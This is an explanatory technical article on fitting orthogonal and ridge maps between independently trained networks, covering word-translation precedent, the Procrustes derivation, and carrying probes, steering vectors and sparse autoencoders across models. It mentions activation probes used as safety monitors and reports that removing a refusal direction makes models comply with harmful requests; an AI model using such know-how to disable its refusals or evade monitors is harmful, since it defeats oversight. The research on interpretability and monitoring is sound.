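# When orthogonal alignment between independently trained representations succeeds and when it breaks

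## What does it mean to align two independently trained networks, and why do it?

Aligning two neural networks means finding a rule that translates one network's internal representations into the other's. Two language models trained separately, from different random starting points or on different text, may answer most questions alike even though the numbers inside them look unrelated. With a good translation rule, a researcher can reuse a tool built for one model in the other instead of rebuilding it. The simplest rule in common use is an orthogonal map, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that preserves all lengths and angles. Such maps work well for some pairs of networks and badly for others. The longest record of their successes and failures comes from an older problem, translating words between languages.

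### Activations and their coordinates

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer applies a linear projection to the token's current vector, computes something from the result (attention layers also use the vectors of other tokens), and adds its output back to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. An activation is the value of that vector at a given layer and token for a given input.

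A single number in an activation need not mean anything by itself. Most tools rest on the assumption that a property such as sentiment or harmfulness corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers. The combination depends on the coordinates the network happens to use, and these can't be determined from its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

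*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on shrinking language models, proves that the internal vectors of a transformer with a common form of normalization can be rotated without changing its output on any input. Multiplying the matrix of starting vectors by any orthogonal matrix Q rotates every token's vector. Multiplying each layer's input weights by the transpose of Q undoes the rotation as the vector enters the layer, and multiplying its output weights by Q gives whatever the layer adds back the same rotation as the rest. The rotation is undone once more at the final matrix, which turns the last vector into a prediction. The normalization step between layers divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change, so the normalized vector is the original one rotated by Q.

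Suppose a toy model has two coordinates and stores harmfulness in the first. A copy of the model rotated by a quarter turn stores it in the second. The two models produce identical text, but a detector that uses the first coordinate works on the original and fails on the copy.

The proof shows that networks with identical behaviour can have different coordinates, but two separate training runs do not produce identical behaviour, and the proof does not imply that the resulting networks differ only by a rotation. The coordinates of a trained model are also not wholly arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigate evidence that some individual coordinates have special significance, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. McCann (2026), however, in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared small transformers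 trained from different random seeds, described them as having the "same function, mutually unintelligible interior coordinates", and reported that a single rotation was enough to reconcile those coordinates.

### Three tools worth carrying

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study what the middle layers of a network contain. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from an activation h, where the vector w is the direction it measures and b sets the threshold. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, built a very simple sentiment probe by averaging a model's activations on 50 positive reviews, subtracting the average on 50 negative ones, and using the difference as w. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has about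 a billion parameters, this probe classified 92% of new reviews correctly. Safety teams also use probes to catch misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service, whereas a probe uses activations the monitored model has already computed. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

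A steering vector changes a model's behaviour, whereas a probe only measures. The user adds the vector as the model runs, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. To get a refusal direction, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. When they added this vector halfway through the layers of Gemma-2-2B, the model refused every harmless request in the test set. Removing the direction makes models comply with many harmful requests.

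A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Its encoder computes which directions are active. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each stands for something a person can recognise. For example, one feature might be active on French text and another on computer code, and a French comment inside a program would be roughly the sum of the two.

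All three tools are written in the coordinates of the model they were built in, the source model. To use one in another model, the target, we have to translate it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, explains that because two models' coordinates differ, a direction "cannot simply be copied between them". Direct copying is impossible when the models' activations differ in size, as with Qwen3-4B (2,560 numbers) and Llama 3.1 8B (4,096), both tested in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026).

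### When is transfer better than rebuilding?

One reason to align two networks is to keep using a probe after the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four safety-related properties on two open models, froze them, and scored them again after twelve kinds of routine update. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05, depending on the fine-tuning method. After quantization, which stores the numbers inside a model at lower precision, only 1% to 3% did. Most of the information was still in the updated model but had moved. Probes retrained on that model recovered most of the loss, and in a targeted test, realigning the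 activations without any labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A successor trained from scratch would probably disturb a frozen probe far more, because a fine-tuned model remains similar to the original.

Alpman and Altun say that if the labelled texts are still available, training a new probe on the new model takes little compute and is usually preferable to transfer. They consider transfer useful when the texts have been deleted, cannot cross a privacy or compliance boundary, or belong to an outside vendor.

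The other motive is to avoid repeating the work of building a tool for each model, and the amount of work varies widely between tools. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for a single model on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, using several language model calls to label each one. Their probe is a small recurrent network rather than a single direction, so transferring it would place greater demands on the map than transferring a linear probe does. For SAEs, most of the work is computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that starting from an SAE transferred from a smaller model can cut the compute needed to train one on a larger model by 50%.

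*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) uses refusal as one of its two test cases for carrying safety interventions across models, but transferring a refusal direction saves few labels. Armstrong and colleagues could rebuild one inside a new model from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts and get 97% of the full effect. They take the direction's successful transfer as evidence that the two models refuse by a corresponding mechanism. That is worth knowing because a finding about one model's internals is ordinarily no evidence about any other's.

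All these uses require access to the target's activations, which companies do not provide when they offer a model only through a text interface.

### The precedent in word translation

Researchers in machine translation had the same problem with word embeddings well before anyone transferred probes between language models. A word embedding assigns one fixed vector to each word of a language. In the skip-gram method, a small network is trained to predict the words that surround a given word, and it learns the vectors in the process. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as *school* and *university*, end up with vectors that are close together. Vector arithmetic can also capture some relations between words. For example, the vector for *king*, minus the vector for *man*, plus the vector for *woman*, is close to the vector for *queen*.

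English and Spanish word embeddings are trained separately on different text, so their coordinates are unrelated. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) noticed that the two sets of embeddings nevertheless had similar shapes. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and rotated them by hand, the English words *one* to *five* and the Spanish words *uno* to *cinco* formed similar patterns. If the shapes are similar, a map learned from some word pairs should also translate others.

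They translated the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language with Google Translate and looked for the matrix W that minimises Σ‖Wx − z‖², where x is the vector of a word and z the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, one multiplies its vector by W and picks the word in the other language whose vector is nearest by cosine, which measures the angle between vectors. This task became known as bilingual lexicon induction. The usual score is precision at 1, the share of test words whose nearest neighbour is the correct translation.

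Mikolov and colleagues correctly translated 33% of the next 1,000 words from English to Spanish using modest amounts of text, and 53% using several billion words. Matching words by their spelling got 13% right on the smaller corpora. The scores somewhat understate the accuracy of their method, because any translation other than the exact dictionary entry counted as an error, even a good synonym.

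Their matrix could stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. In *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015) argued against allowing this because the procedure used three different measures. Training the embeddings used inner products, which depend on vector length; fitting the map used squared distance; and choosing a translation used the angle between vectors. The three agree if every word vector has length one. The map must then send unit vectors to unit vectors, and for two spaces of equal dimension they met that condition by making the map orthogonal.

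With 300 dimensions in each language, precision at 1 rose from 30% with the free linear map to 39% with the orthogonal one. With 700, it rose from 21% to 41%. The free map got worse as dimensions increased and the orthogonal one did not, as we would expect if the free map was overfitting its training pairs. But the comparison changed both the vectors' norms and the type of map, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the orthogonal constraint alone.

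A rotation can align two sets of vectors only if they already have the same shape. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?*, call this the assumption that the spaces are isomorphic, meaning that the inner products between words are the same in both languages. This is never exactly true, so the useful assumption is that the spaces are approximately isomorphic. The approximation is much worse for some language pairs than for others. In their results, an orthogonal map without preprocessing translated 81% of words correctly from English to Spanish and 2% from English to Japanese.

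### From languages to models

The two problems match piece by piece.

| Between languages | Between models |
|---|---|
| Language | Model |
| Word | Prompt |
| Word vector | Activation at a chosen layer and token |
| Bilingual dictionary | Prompts run through both models |
| Translation accuracy (precision at 1) | Recovery of the native tool's effect |

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took language models each trained on only one language and fitted a rotation between their activations on translated sentences. They then rotated an activation from the English model and inserted it into the German model while it was completing a factual sentence. In most cases, the German model switched to the answer the English model would have given.

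Recovery, in the last row of the table, compares a carried tool with the native tool, which is the same kind of tool built directly in the target. Armstrong and colleagues define it as (carried − baseline) / (native − baseline), where each term is a measured effect such as the share of harmless requests refused. For probes, the baseline is guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. On XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that resemble them, Alpman and Altun report an AUROC of 0.97 for carried probes and 0.98 for native ones, so recovery is about 98%.

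Probe transfer and translation accuracy test different things. To translate well, a map has to place each of thousands of words closer to its own counterpart than to any other word, whereas to transfer a probe it only has to map one direction correctly. A map could therefore translate poorly and still transfer a working probe, or translate well on average and get the probe's direction wrong. Results on one test are hypotheses about the other and have to be checked there.

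The greatest practical difference is in the anchors, the paired items used to fit the map. Running any prompt through two open models yields a pair. Alpman and Altun used 600 neutral sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, and Armstrong and colleagues used 5,400 ordinary questions, none of which needed labeling. The models may split the text into different tokens, so both teams compared activations only at the last token of each prompt. Otherwise the pairing is exact, whereas dictionary pairs are inexact because words have several senses and translations.

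Dictionaries were harder to get. Mikolov and colleagues got theirs from an existing translation system, and for many languages no good one existed. Much later research therefore tried to match words without a dictionary, using only the shapes of the two spaces. Such a method can fail because it guesses the pairs wrongly, even where a good rotation exists. Such failures matter little for models, where the pairs are easy to get. The failures that matter are those that persist even with a dictionary. English to Japanese is one example, since Zhang and colleagues fitted that map on a dictionary of 5,000 source words.

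## How is an orthogonal map fitted, and what does it preserve?

Fitting an orthogonal map requires running the anchors through each model once and doing one standard matrix computation, with no training loop. The result is a matrix Q, and multiplying a source activation by Q gives an estimate of the target's activation on the same text.

### From prompts to paired vectors

Fitting a map first requires choosing which layer and which token to compare. Alpman and Altun formatted each anchor sentence with each model's own chat template and took the activation at the last token, about 60% of the way through the layers. They fixed this depth beforehand to avoid tuning it on the target. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors among a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, and fixed their depth at about 44%. Chen and colleagues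 fixed only the source layer and searched for the target layer whose activations correlated best with it. Zhou and colleagues, instead of using a single token, averaged over all the tokens of a sentence, with more weight on the later ones, whose activations can carry information from all the tokens before them.

The next step is centring, which means subtracting from every activation the mean over that model's anchors. A rotation turns vectors about the origin and can't shift them. If an orthogonal map took every source vector exactly to its partner, it would also take the source mean to the target mean. Orthogonal maps preserve length, so the two means would have to be equally long. Zhang and colleagues give this argument for word vectors. Centring meets this condition by making both means zero.

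The same argument applies to each pair, so an anchor and its partner must have the same length. Zhang and colleagues therefore also rescale every word vector to length one. Doing each step once is not enough, because rescaling moves the mean and centring changes the lengths. For example, the vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1) average to zero, but after rescaling to length one they average to about (0.04, 0.18). Zhang and colleagues instead alternated the two steps for five rounds, and proved that the process converges.

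Activation lengths can differ between models by far more than this. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation has length about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. An orthogonal map preserves length, so a Llama vector mapped into Gemma is thousands of times too short. This hardly matters for a probe, because multiplying all its scores by a positive constant doesn't change their order. For steering, Sadeghi and Becker keep only the mapped vector's direction and choose a new strength for the target model.

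### Why the singular value decomposition gives the best rotation

Write aᵢ for the i-th centred source anchor and bᵢ for the target's centred activation on the same prompt. We want the matrix Q that minimises

Σ‖Qaᵢ − bᵢ‖²

subject to QᵀQ = I, the condition that makes Q orthogonal (I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is).

Each term of the sum expands to ‖Qaᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖² − 2bᵢᵀQaᵢ. Because Q preserves length, ‖Qaᵢ‖² equals ‖aᵢ‖², so the first two parts are the same for every orthogonal Q. Minimising the error therefore means maximising Σbᵢᵀ(Qaᵢ), the total inner product between the rotated source anchors and their partners. Long vectors count for more in this total than short ones.

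The total depends on the anchors only through the matrix C = Σbᵢaᵢᵀ, which is the cross-covariance of the two models up to a constant factor. Its entry in row j and column k is large and positive when the target's coordinate j and the source's coordinate k tend to rise and fall together. The quantity to maximise is then tr(QᵀC), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as C = USVᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and S is zero except for non-negative numbers s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal, the singular values. In other words, C turns a vector, stretches it along the axes and turns it again. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so

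tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUS) = Σzₖₖsₖ, with Z = VᵀQᵀU.

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and so is orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed s₁ + s₂ + …, and it reaches that bound when Z is the identity. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I gives

Q = UVᵀ.

Fitting the map means decomposing C, discarding the stretch S and multiplying the two outer factors. The remaining squared error is Σ‖aᵢ‖² + Σ‖bᵢ‖² − 2Σsₖ.

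The orthogonal Procrustes problem is named after the bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed. Ten Berge, writing in *Psychometrika*, cites solutions going back to 1952. The derivation allows reflections, which is acceptable here because the symmetry that Ashkboos and colleagues proved for transformers holds for every orthogonal matrix, including reflections.

### A worked example

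Suppose that each model has two coordinates and that three anchors give these centred activations:

| Anchor | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | (1, −3) |

The target vectors are the source vectors rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, with the second coordinate then stretched by 1.5. Someone fitting a map sees only the vectors and doesn't know this.

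Adding the three products bᵢaᵢᵀ gives a matrix C with rows (−2, −2) and (12, 3). Its singular values are about 12.61 and 1.43. Multiplying the outer factors of its SVD gives a Q with rows (0.071, −0.997) and (0.997, 0.071), a rotation by 85.9 degrees. In two dimensions, we can check this without the SVD. A rotation by the angle θ has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), so tr(QᵀC) is cos θ + 14 sin θ, which is largest when tan θ = 14, at about 85.9 degrees.

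The best-fitting rotation is 85.9 degrees, which leaves a squared error of 1.93. The data were produced by a 90-degree turn and a stretch, but rotating by 90 degrees would leave a squared error of 2. A rotation cannot stretch the data, so it can reduce the error caused by the stretch only by changing the angle slightly.

An orthogonal map preserves lengths and angles, so it also preserves the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of vectors. Anchors 1 and 3 have an inner product of −4 and an angle of 153.4 degrees between them in the source, compared with −9 and 161.6 degrees in the target. Rotating the source changes neither of its values. An exact orthogonal fit exists if and only if the two Gram matrices are equal.

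Multiplying the rotated vectors by the best overall scale factor cuts the error from 1.93 to 0.30. That factor is Σsₖ / Σ‖aᵢ‖², which is 1.40 here. Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, dates this extension to 1970. The factor changes all lengths in the same proportion and preserves angles, so it can't account for a stretch along only one axis.

### What a ridge map may do

Without the orthogonality condition, the problem becomes ordinary least squares, where M can be any matrix. The solution is M = C(Σaᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹. In the example, Σaᵢaᵢᵀ has rows (8, 2) and (2, 2), and M has rows (0, −1) and (1.5, 0). This M is exactly the quarter turn followed by the stretch, and the error is zero.

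With real activations the same freedom is a hazard. A map between two models 4,096 numbers wide has nearly 17 million entries, and when there are fewer anchors than dimensions the inverse in the formula doesn't exist. A ridge map adds a penalty on large entries. It minimises

Σ‖Maᵢ − bᵢ‖² + α‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries and α sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

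M = C(Σaᵢaᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and chose α by its performance on another 3,200.

A ridge map can stretch one direction, shrink another almost to nothing, and make right angles oblique. The fit also determines the map's overall scale. The penalty shrinks the map more along directions where the source anchors have smaller components. Compared with plain least squares, it multiplies the map's effect along a principal direction of the source anchors by λ/(λ + α), where λ is the sum of the anchors' squared components along that direction. In the example, the two values of λ are 8.6 and 1.4, so with α = 2 the map keeps 81% of its strength along the main direction but only 41% along the minor one. This is a reasonable defence against noise, but it also weakens any concept that lies along a low-variance direction.

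The table compares what the four maps do to the three anchors. The angle between anchors 1 and 3 ought to become 161.6 degrees.

| Map | Squared error | Angle between anchors 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1.93 | 153.4° |
| Rotation with one scale factor | 0.30 | 153.4° |
| Least squares | 0 | 161.6° |
| Ridge, α = 2 | 1.19 | 170.5° |

The ridge map fits the anchors more closely than the plain rotation, but its angle error is slightly larger and has the opposite sign, because it flattens the minor direction. A closer fit therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate angles, and which matters more for a tool carried across by the map has to be tested.

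### Unequal widths and too few anchors

When two models differ in width, the map Q is rectangular, but the same fitting procedure still works. From Qwen3-4B to Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Q has 4,096 rows and 2,560 columns. Its columns have length one and are perpendicular to one another, so Q preserves all lengths and angles and maps the source space onto a 2,560-dimensional subspace of the target space. Mapped vectors have no component in the 1,536 dimensions orthogonal to that subspace.

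Going from Llama to Qwen is harder, since 4,096 perpendicular directions can't fit into 2,560 dimensions. The formula now gives a matrix with perpendicular rows, which keeps lengths and angles inside a 2,560-dimensional subspace of the source and sends everything perpendicular to that subspace to zero. The first step of the derivation also fails because ‖Qaᵢ‖² now depends on Q, so UVᵀ doesn't necessarily minimise the forward error. It does minimise the error in the reverse direction, where Qᵀ maps the target's anchors into the source. Mathematicians call both kinds of matrix semi-orthogonal.

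The number of anchors sets a second limit, and often a tighter one. Centred anchors sum to zero, so the last one follows from all the others, and 600 of them span at most 599 directions. The matrix C then has at most 599 non-zero singular values. For all other directions the anchors contain no information about where to send what, and the corresponding columns of U and V are arbitrary. Alpman and Altun leave them out, dropping every singular value below a hundred-thousandth of the largest. (With so few anchors they can also avoid decomposing a matrix with thousands of rows. They first write each model's anchors in a basis of at most 600 directions and decompose a 600-by-600 matrix.)

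Their map out of Qwen3-4B therefore covers less than a quarter of the source's dimensions, and it preserves lengths and angles only within that subspace. It removes any part of a probe's direction that lies outside the span of the anchors. Alpman and Altun estimate that the limited span lowered the highest attainable cosine between a carried mean-difference probe and the native one by 10.5% for harmful requests and by 30.4% for the difficulty of mathematics problems, though the second figure comes from a small sample. More anchors, or more varied ones, would enlarge the span.

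Standard software can complete Q to a full-rank orthogonal matrix, and the result passes every check of orthogonality. But the completed part is arbitrary, and a probe that depends on it is no better than a random direction.

### Carrying a steering vector and carrying a probe

A steering vector and a probe need different treatment even when they contain the same numbers, because a steering vector is added to an activation and a probe measures one. Suppose the fitted map is h_B ≈ Mh_A + c, where h_A and h_B are the source and target models' activations on the same text. Adding a steering vector v to h_A changes the mapped activation from Mh_A + c to M(h_A + v) + c. The offset c cancels in the difference, so the corresponding steering vector in the target model is Mv.

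A probe has to give a target activation the score that the source would have given to the same text. In the target only h_B is available, so we need the reverse map, h_A ≈ Nh_B + d. Substituting this into the source score wᵀh_A gives

wᵀNh_B + wᵀd = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀd.

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw, where N is the reverse map and w is the old direction. Sadeghi and Becker call the two rules the steering law and the probe law.

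For an orthogonal map Q between spaces of equal width, the reverse map is Qᵀ. Its transpose is Q, so the probe w and the steering vector v are both multiplied by Q, becoming Qw and Qv. The same holds for semi-orthogonal maps as long as the user takes Qᵀ as the reverse map.

Ridge maps give two different answers. Writing out both formulas makes the reason visible:

- steering law: C(Σaᵢaᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹v
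- probe law: (Σbᵢbᵢᵀ + αI)⁻¹Cw

The first divides out the source's variation, and the second divides out the target's. The two results point the same way if the anchors vary equally in every direction in both models, but real activations don't vary equally. The reverse ridge map is also not the inverse of the forward one, and this is true of any imperfect fit, even without a penalty. If each model had a single coordinate, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, least squares would give a slope of 0.8 in both directions, whereas the inverse of 0.8 is 1.25.

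In the worked example, the direction (1, 3), used as a probe in the source, gives the three anchors scores of 2, 3 and −5. Under the probe law, the exact least-squares map sends it to (−3, 0.67), which gives the same scores in the target. Under the steering law, the map sends it to (−3, 1.5). This is the correct displacement, but used as a probe it gives scores of 4.5, 3 and −7.5, which reverses the order of anchors 1 and 2. The rotation sends the direction to (−2.92, 1.21) for both probing and steering. This vector also scores anchor 1 above anchor 2, so using one rule for both doesn't ensure that a probe still ranks the anchors correctly when the two spaces differ by more than a rotation.

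The choice of law makes a large difference in real models. Sadeghi and Becker carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment between all six ordered pairs of their three models. With ridge maps and the probe law, the carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. Under the steering law, probes carried into Llama and Qwen kept 62% to 87%, but those carried into Gemma kept only −10% to 17%. A negative figure means the probe ranked examples worse than chance. This is probably because much of the variation in Gemma's activations is unrelated to either concept. The steering law does not divide that variation out, so it can dominate the probe's score.

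The opposite mistake, using the probe law to carry a direction meant for steering, is just as serious. Gemma's mean-difference directions steered the other two models 62% to 81% as strongly as those models' own directions when carried by the steering law. They had almost no effect when carried by the probe law, and the effect for truthfulness was slightly negative. Anyone who uses a ridge map to move a mean-difference direction for both detecting a concept and steering toward it therefore needs two versions, one carried by each law.

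Transferring a sparse autoencoder requires both laws, because its encoder works like a set of probes and its decoder like a set of steering vectors. Chen and colleagues transfer the encoder with the reverse map and the decoder with the forward map. This is the same as translating a target activation into the source space, running the original autoencoder there and translating the output back. They train the two maps together, with a penalty that pushes each toward the inverse of the other. The width limit still applies, so an autoencoder transferred from a smaller model to a larger one can detect and write features only within a subspace that has no more dimensions than the smaller model's activations. Chen and colleagues say this partly explains why their transferred autoencoder, until they trained it further, performed worse than one trained directly on the larger model.

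A deployed probe also has a threshold, which must be transferred along with its weights. If the source probe computes wᵀh_A + β, and the two anchor means are μ_A and μ_B, then after an orthogonal map Q the constant becomes β + wᵀμ_A − (Qw)ᵀμ_B. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a monitor with the wrong constant can have a perfect AUROC and still flag every prompt or none.

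## Why would two independently trained networks differ by a rotation?

The Procrustes formula returns a rotation for any two sets of anchors, even unrelated ones. The rotation fits well only if the two networks arrange the anchors in nearly the same shape. Theory gives some reason to expect similar shapes, but the strongest theorems concern a kind of training that language models don't use, and much of the evidence for language models comes from measurements.

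### Equal Gram matrices

A rotation leaves every inner product unchanged, so an exact fit requires equal Gram matrices. Equal Gram matrices are also sufficient when the two models have equal width. To prove this, let the columns of A be the centred source anchors a₁, …, aₙ and the columns of B be their partners b₁, …, bₙ. The Gram matrices are then AᵀA and BᵀB.

If AᵀA = BᵀB, send each combination Σcᵢaᵢ to the combination Σcᵢbᵢ with the same weights. For any weights c,

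‖Σcᵢbᵢ‖² = cᵀBᵀBc = cᵀAᵀAc = ‖Σcᵢaᵢ‖².

If two weighted sums of the source vectors are equal, their difference has length zero. Because the Gram matrices are equal, the corresponding difference in the target also has length zero. Mapping each weighted sum of source vectors to the same weighted sum of target vectors is therefore a well-defined linear map that preserves length. Any rotation between the remaining dimensions extends this map to an orthogonal matrix. If the Gram matrices are only proportional, the same argument gives a rotation with one overall scale factor.

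If two networks have equal Gram matrices, their representations of the prompts have the same lengths, angles and distances. This is a much stronger condition than having the same nearest neighbours. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 10, but no rotation turns one set into the other, even with rescaling.

### What next-token prediction leaves open

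A language model ends by multiplying its final vector h by a table with one row w for each token in its vocabulary. The products wᵀh are the tokens' scores, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. It affects h only through these scores, so it leaves h partly undetermined. Any invertible matrix G can replace h with Gh and each w with G⁻ᵀw, because

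(G⁻ᵀw)ᵀGh = wᵀh.

For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every h by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every w by ten doesn't change any prediction, but it changes the angles between the vectors h. Identical predictions therefore don't guarantee equal Gram matrices.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that an invertible linear map is also the most by which the final vectors can differ. Suppose two models of width m give every token the same probability in every context. The ratio of the probabilities of two tokens y and z is then the same in both. In its logarithm the softmax denominators cancel, leaving

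(w_y − w_z)ᵀh = (w′_y − w′_z)ᵀh′.

The differences for m such pairs of tokens form the columns of two matrices, L and L′, one for each network. Then Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′, and if both matrices are invertible, h′ = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀh, so the same linear map takes h to h′ in every context. The proof needs at least m + 1 tokens whose differences span the space, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands normally has them. Roeder and colleagues show that BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the required form.

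This result has two limits for tool transfer. It assumes that the networks make identical predictions, which separate training runs never produce, although Roeder and colleagues found that networks came closer to a linear relation with more data, capacity and training. It also covers only the final vector, whereas most probes and steering vectors are used in middle layers. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) instead studies whether a network trained with cross-entropy recovers the variables that generated its data, but neither result guarantees a rotation.

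### Objectives that do fix a rotation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) compares representations directly, learning to give similar vectors to two inputs that belong together, such as two captions of one photograph. Giving every input the same vector would satisfy this, so the training objective includes a term to prevent it. One version whitens the output, giving it mean zero and identity covariance, so it varies equally in every direction. If h and Mh are both whitened, the covariance of Mh, which is MMᵀ, must be the identity. M is therefore orthogonal and cannot stretch the representation.

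Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, used this setting to prove that separately trained encoders can agree up to one rotation, even if one sees images and the other text. They assume that there are finitely many world states and that each input determines its state. The training pairs link these states into a graph. When both encoders train on the same graph, the best k-dimensional embedding comes from the graph's top k eigenvectors, and it is unique up to a rotation if there is a gap between the k-th non-trivial eigenvalue and the next.

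Li (2026) objected in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the paper's motivating example has no such gap. Two observations of one scene share the same state, so the graph never links different states. Every whitened function of the state then has zero error, and two optimal encoders can be so unrelated that no rotation brings them closer. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, the optimal encoders form a family of dimension 436, whereas the rotations of any one encoder form a family of dimension 28. The theorem still holds for pairs that link different states, but its assumptions don't match the paper's experiments because a caption describes only part of an image. Balestriero and LeCun partly acknowledge this mismatch.

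Those experiments still suggest that the training objective affects how well a rotation aligns two networks. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a single rotation-like map between small text encoders and DINOv2, an image model trained without text. An encoder trained on pairs of matching captions ranked the correct caption first for 24.6% of 1,000 test images. The same network trained to predict the next token of the same captions did so for 11.8%, compared with 0.1% by chance. Balestriero and LeCun also show that next-token prediction determines the representation only up to an invertible linear map, as Roeder and colleagues found.

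### What normalization rules out

Most transformers have a further constraint, because each layer normalizes the residual stream before using it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, worked out which changes of coordinates this permits. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, rescales a vector of d numbers to a fixed length:

n(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖.

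If we replace h with Mh, the layer can behave as before only if its next linear step can undo the change. This requires a fixed matrix T such that n(Mh) = Tn(h) for every h.

A stretch fails this test. If M doubles the first of two coordinates, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep their directions, so normalization returns them unchanged and T has to be the identity. But M sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), which points in a new direction, and the identity can't change a vector's direction.

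The general proof is also short. Writing out n(Mh) = Tn(h) and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

M⁻¹Th = (‖h‖ / ‖Mh‖) h.

The linear map M⁻¹T therefore sends every vector to a multiple of itself, which is possible only if the multiple is the same for all vectors. So ‖Mh‖ / ‖h‖ is constant, and M is a rotation with one overall scale factor. Ashkboos and colleagues had shown that rotating the stream is harmless, and it follows that rotations, with or without rescaling, are the only harmless linear maps. LayerNorm also allows adding the same amount to every coordinate, because it subtracts the mean.

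The angles inside a normalized model thus follow from what the model computes, so it makes sense to compare them with another model's angles. This argument doesn't show that the two sets of angles agree. They would agree at the last layer if two RMSNorm models made identical predictions. By the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, the models' normalized final vectors would then differ by a linear map A. These vectors would also all have the same length, and over a sufficiently varied set of texts, only an orthogonal A preserves all those lengths. For middle layers, or for models whose predictions are merely similar, we have to measure the agreement.

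### Measuring agreement with the Jacobian lens

Murphy and Brostow measured it with the Jacobian lens, a method from earlier work on Claude models. It gives each word a direction at a chosen layer, the one that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A small change δ to the layer's vector changes the final vector by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final vector with respect to the earlier one. They average J over many texts and positions, adding up the effects on the current token and all later ones. If u is the word's row in the output table, adjusted for the final normalization, the word's score changes in proportion to

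uᵀJδ = (Jᵀu)ᵀδ.

The word's Jacobian-lens vector is v = Jᵀu. It describes how the model would respond to a change in its activations, and is not itself an activation, which makes it a natural steering vector. The inner product of the vectors for *dog* and *puppy* predicts how much steering toward *dog* also raises *puppy*. So when two models have proportional Gram matrices for these vectors, the predicted effects of steering toward one word on the other words follow the same pattern in both models.

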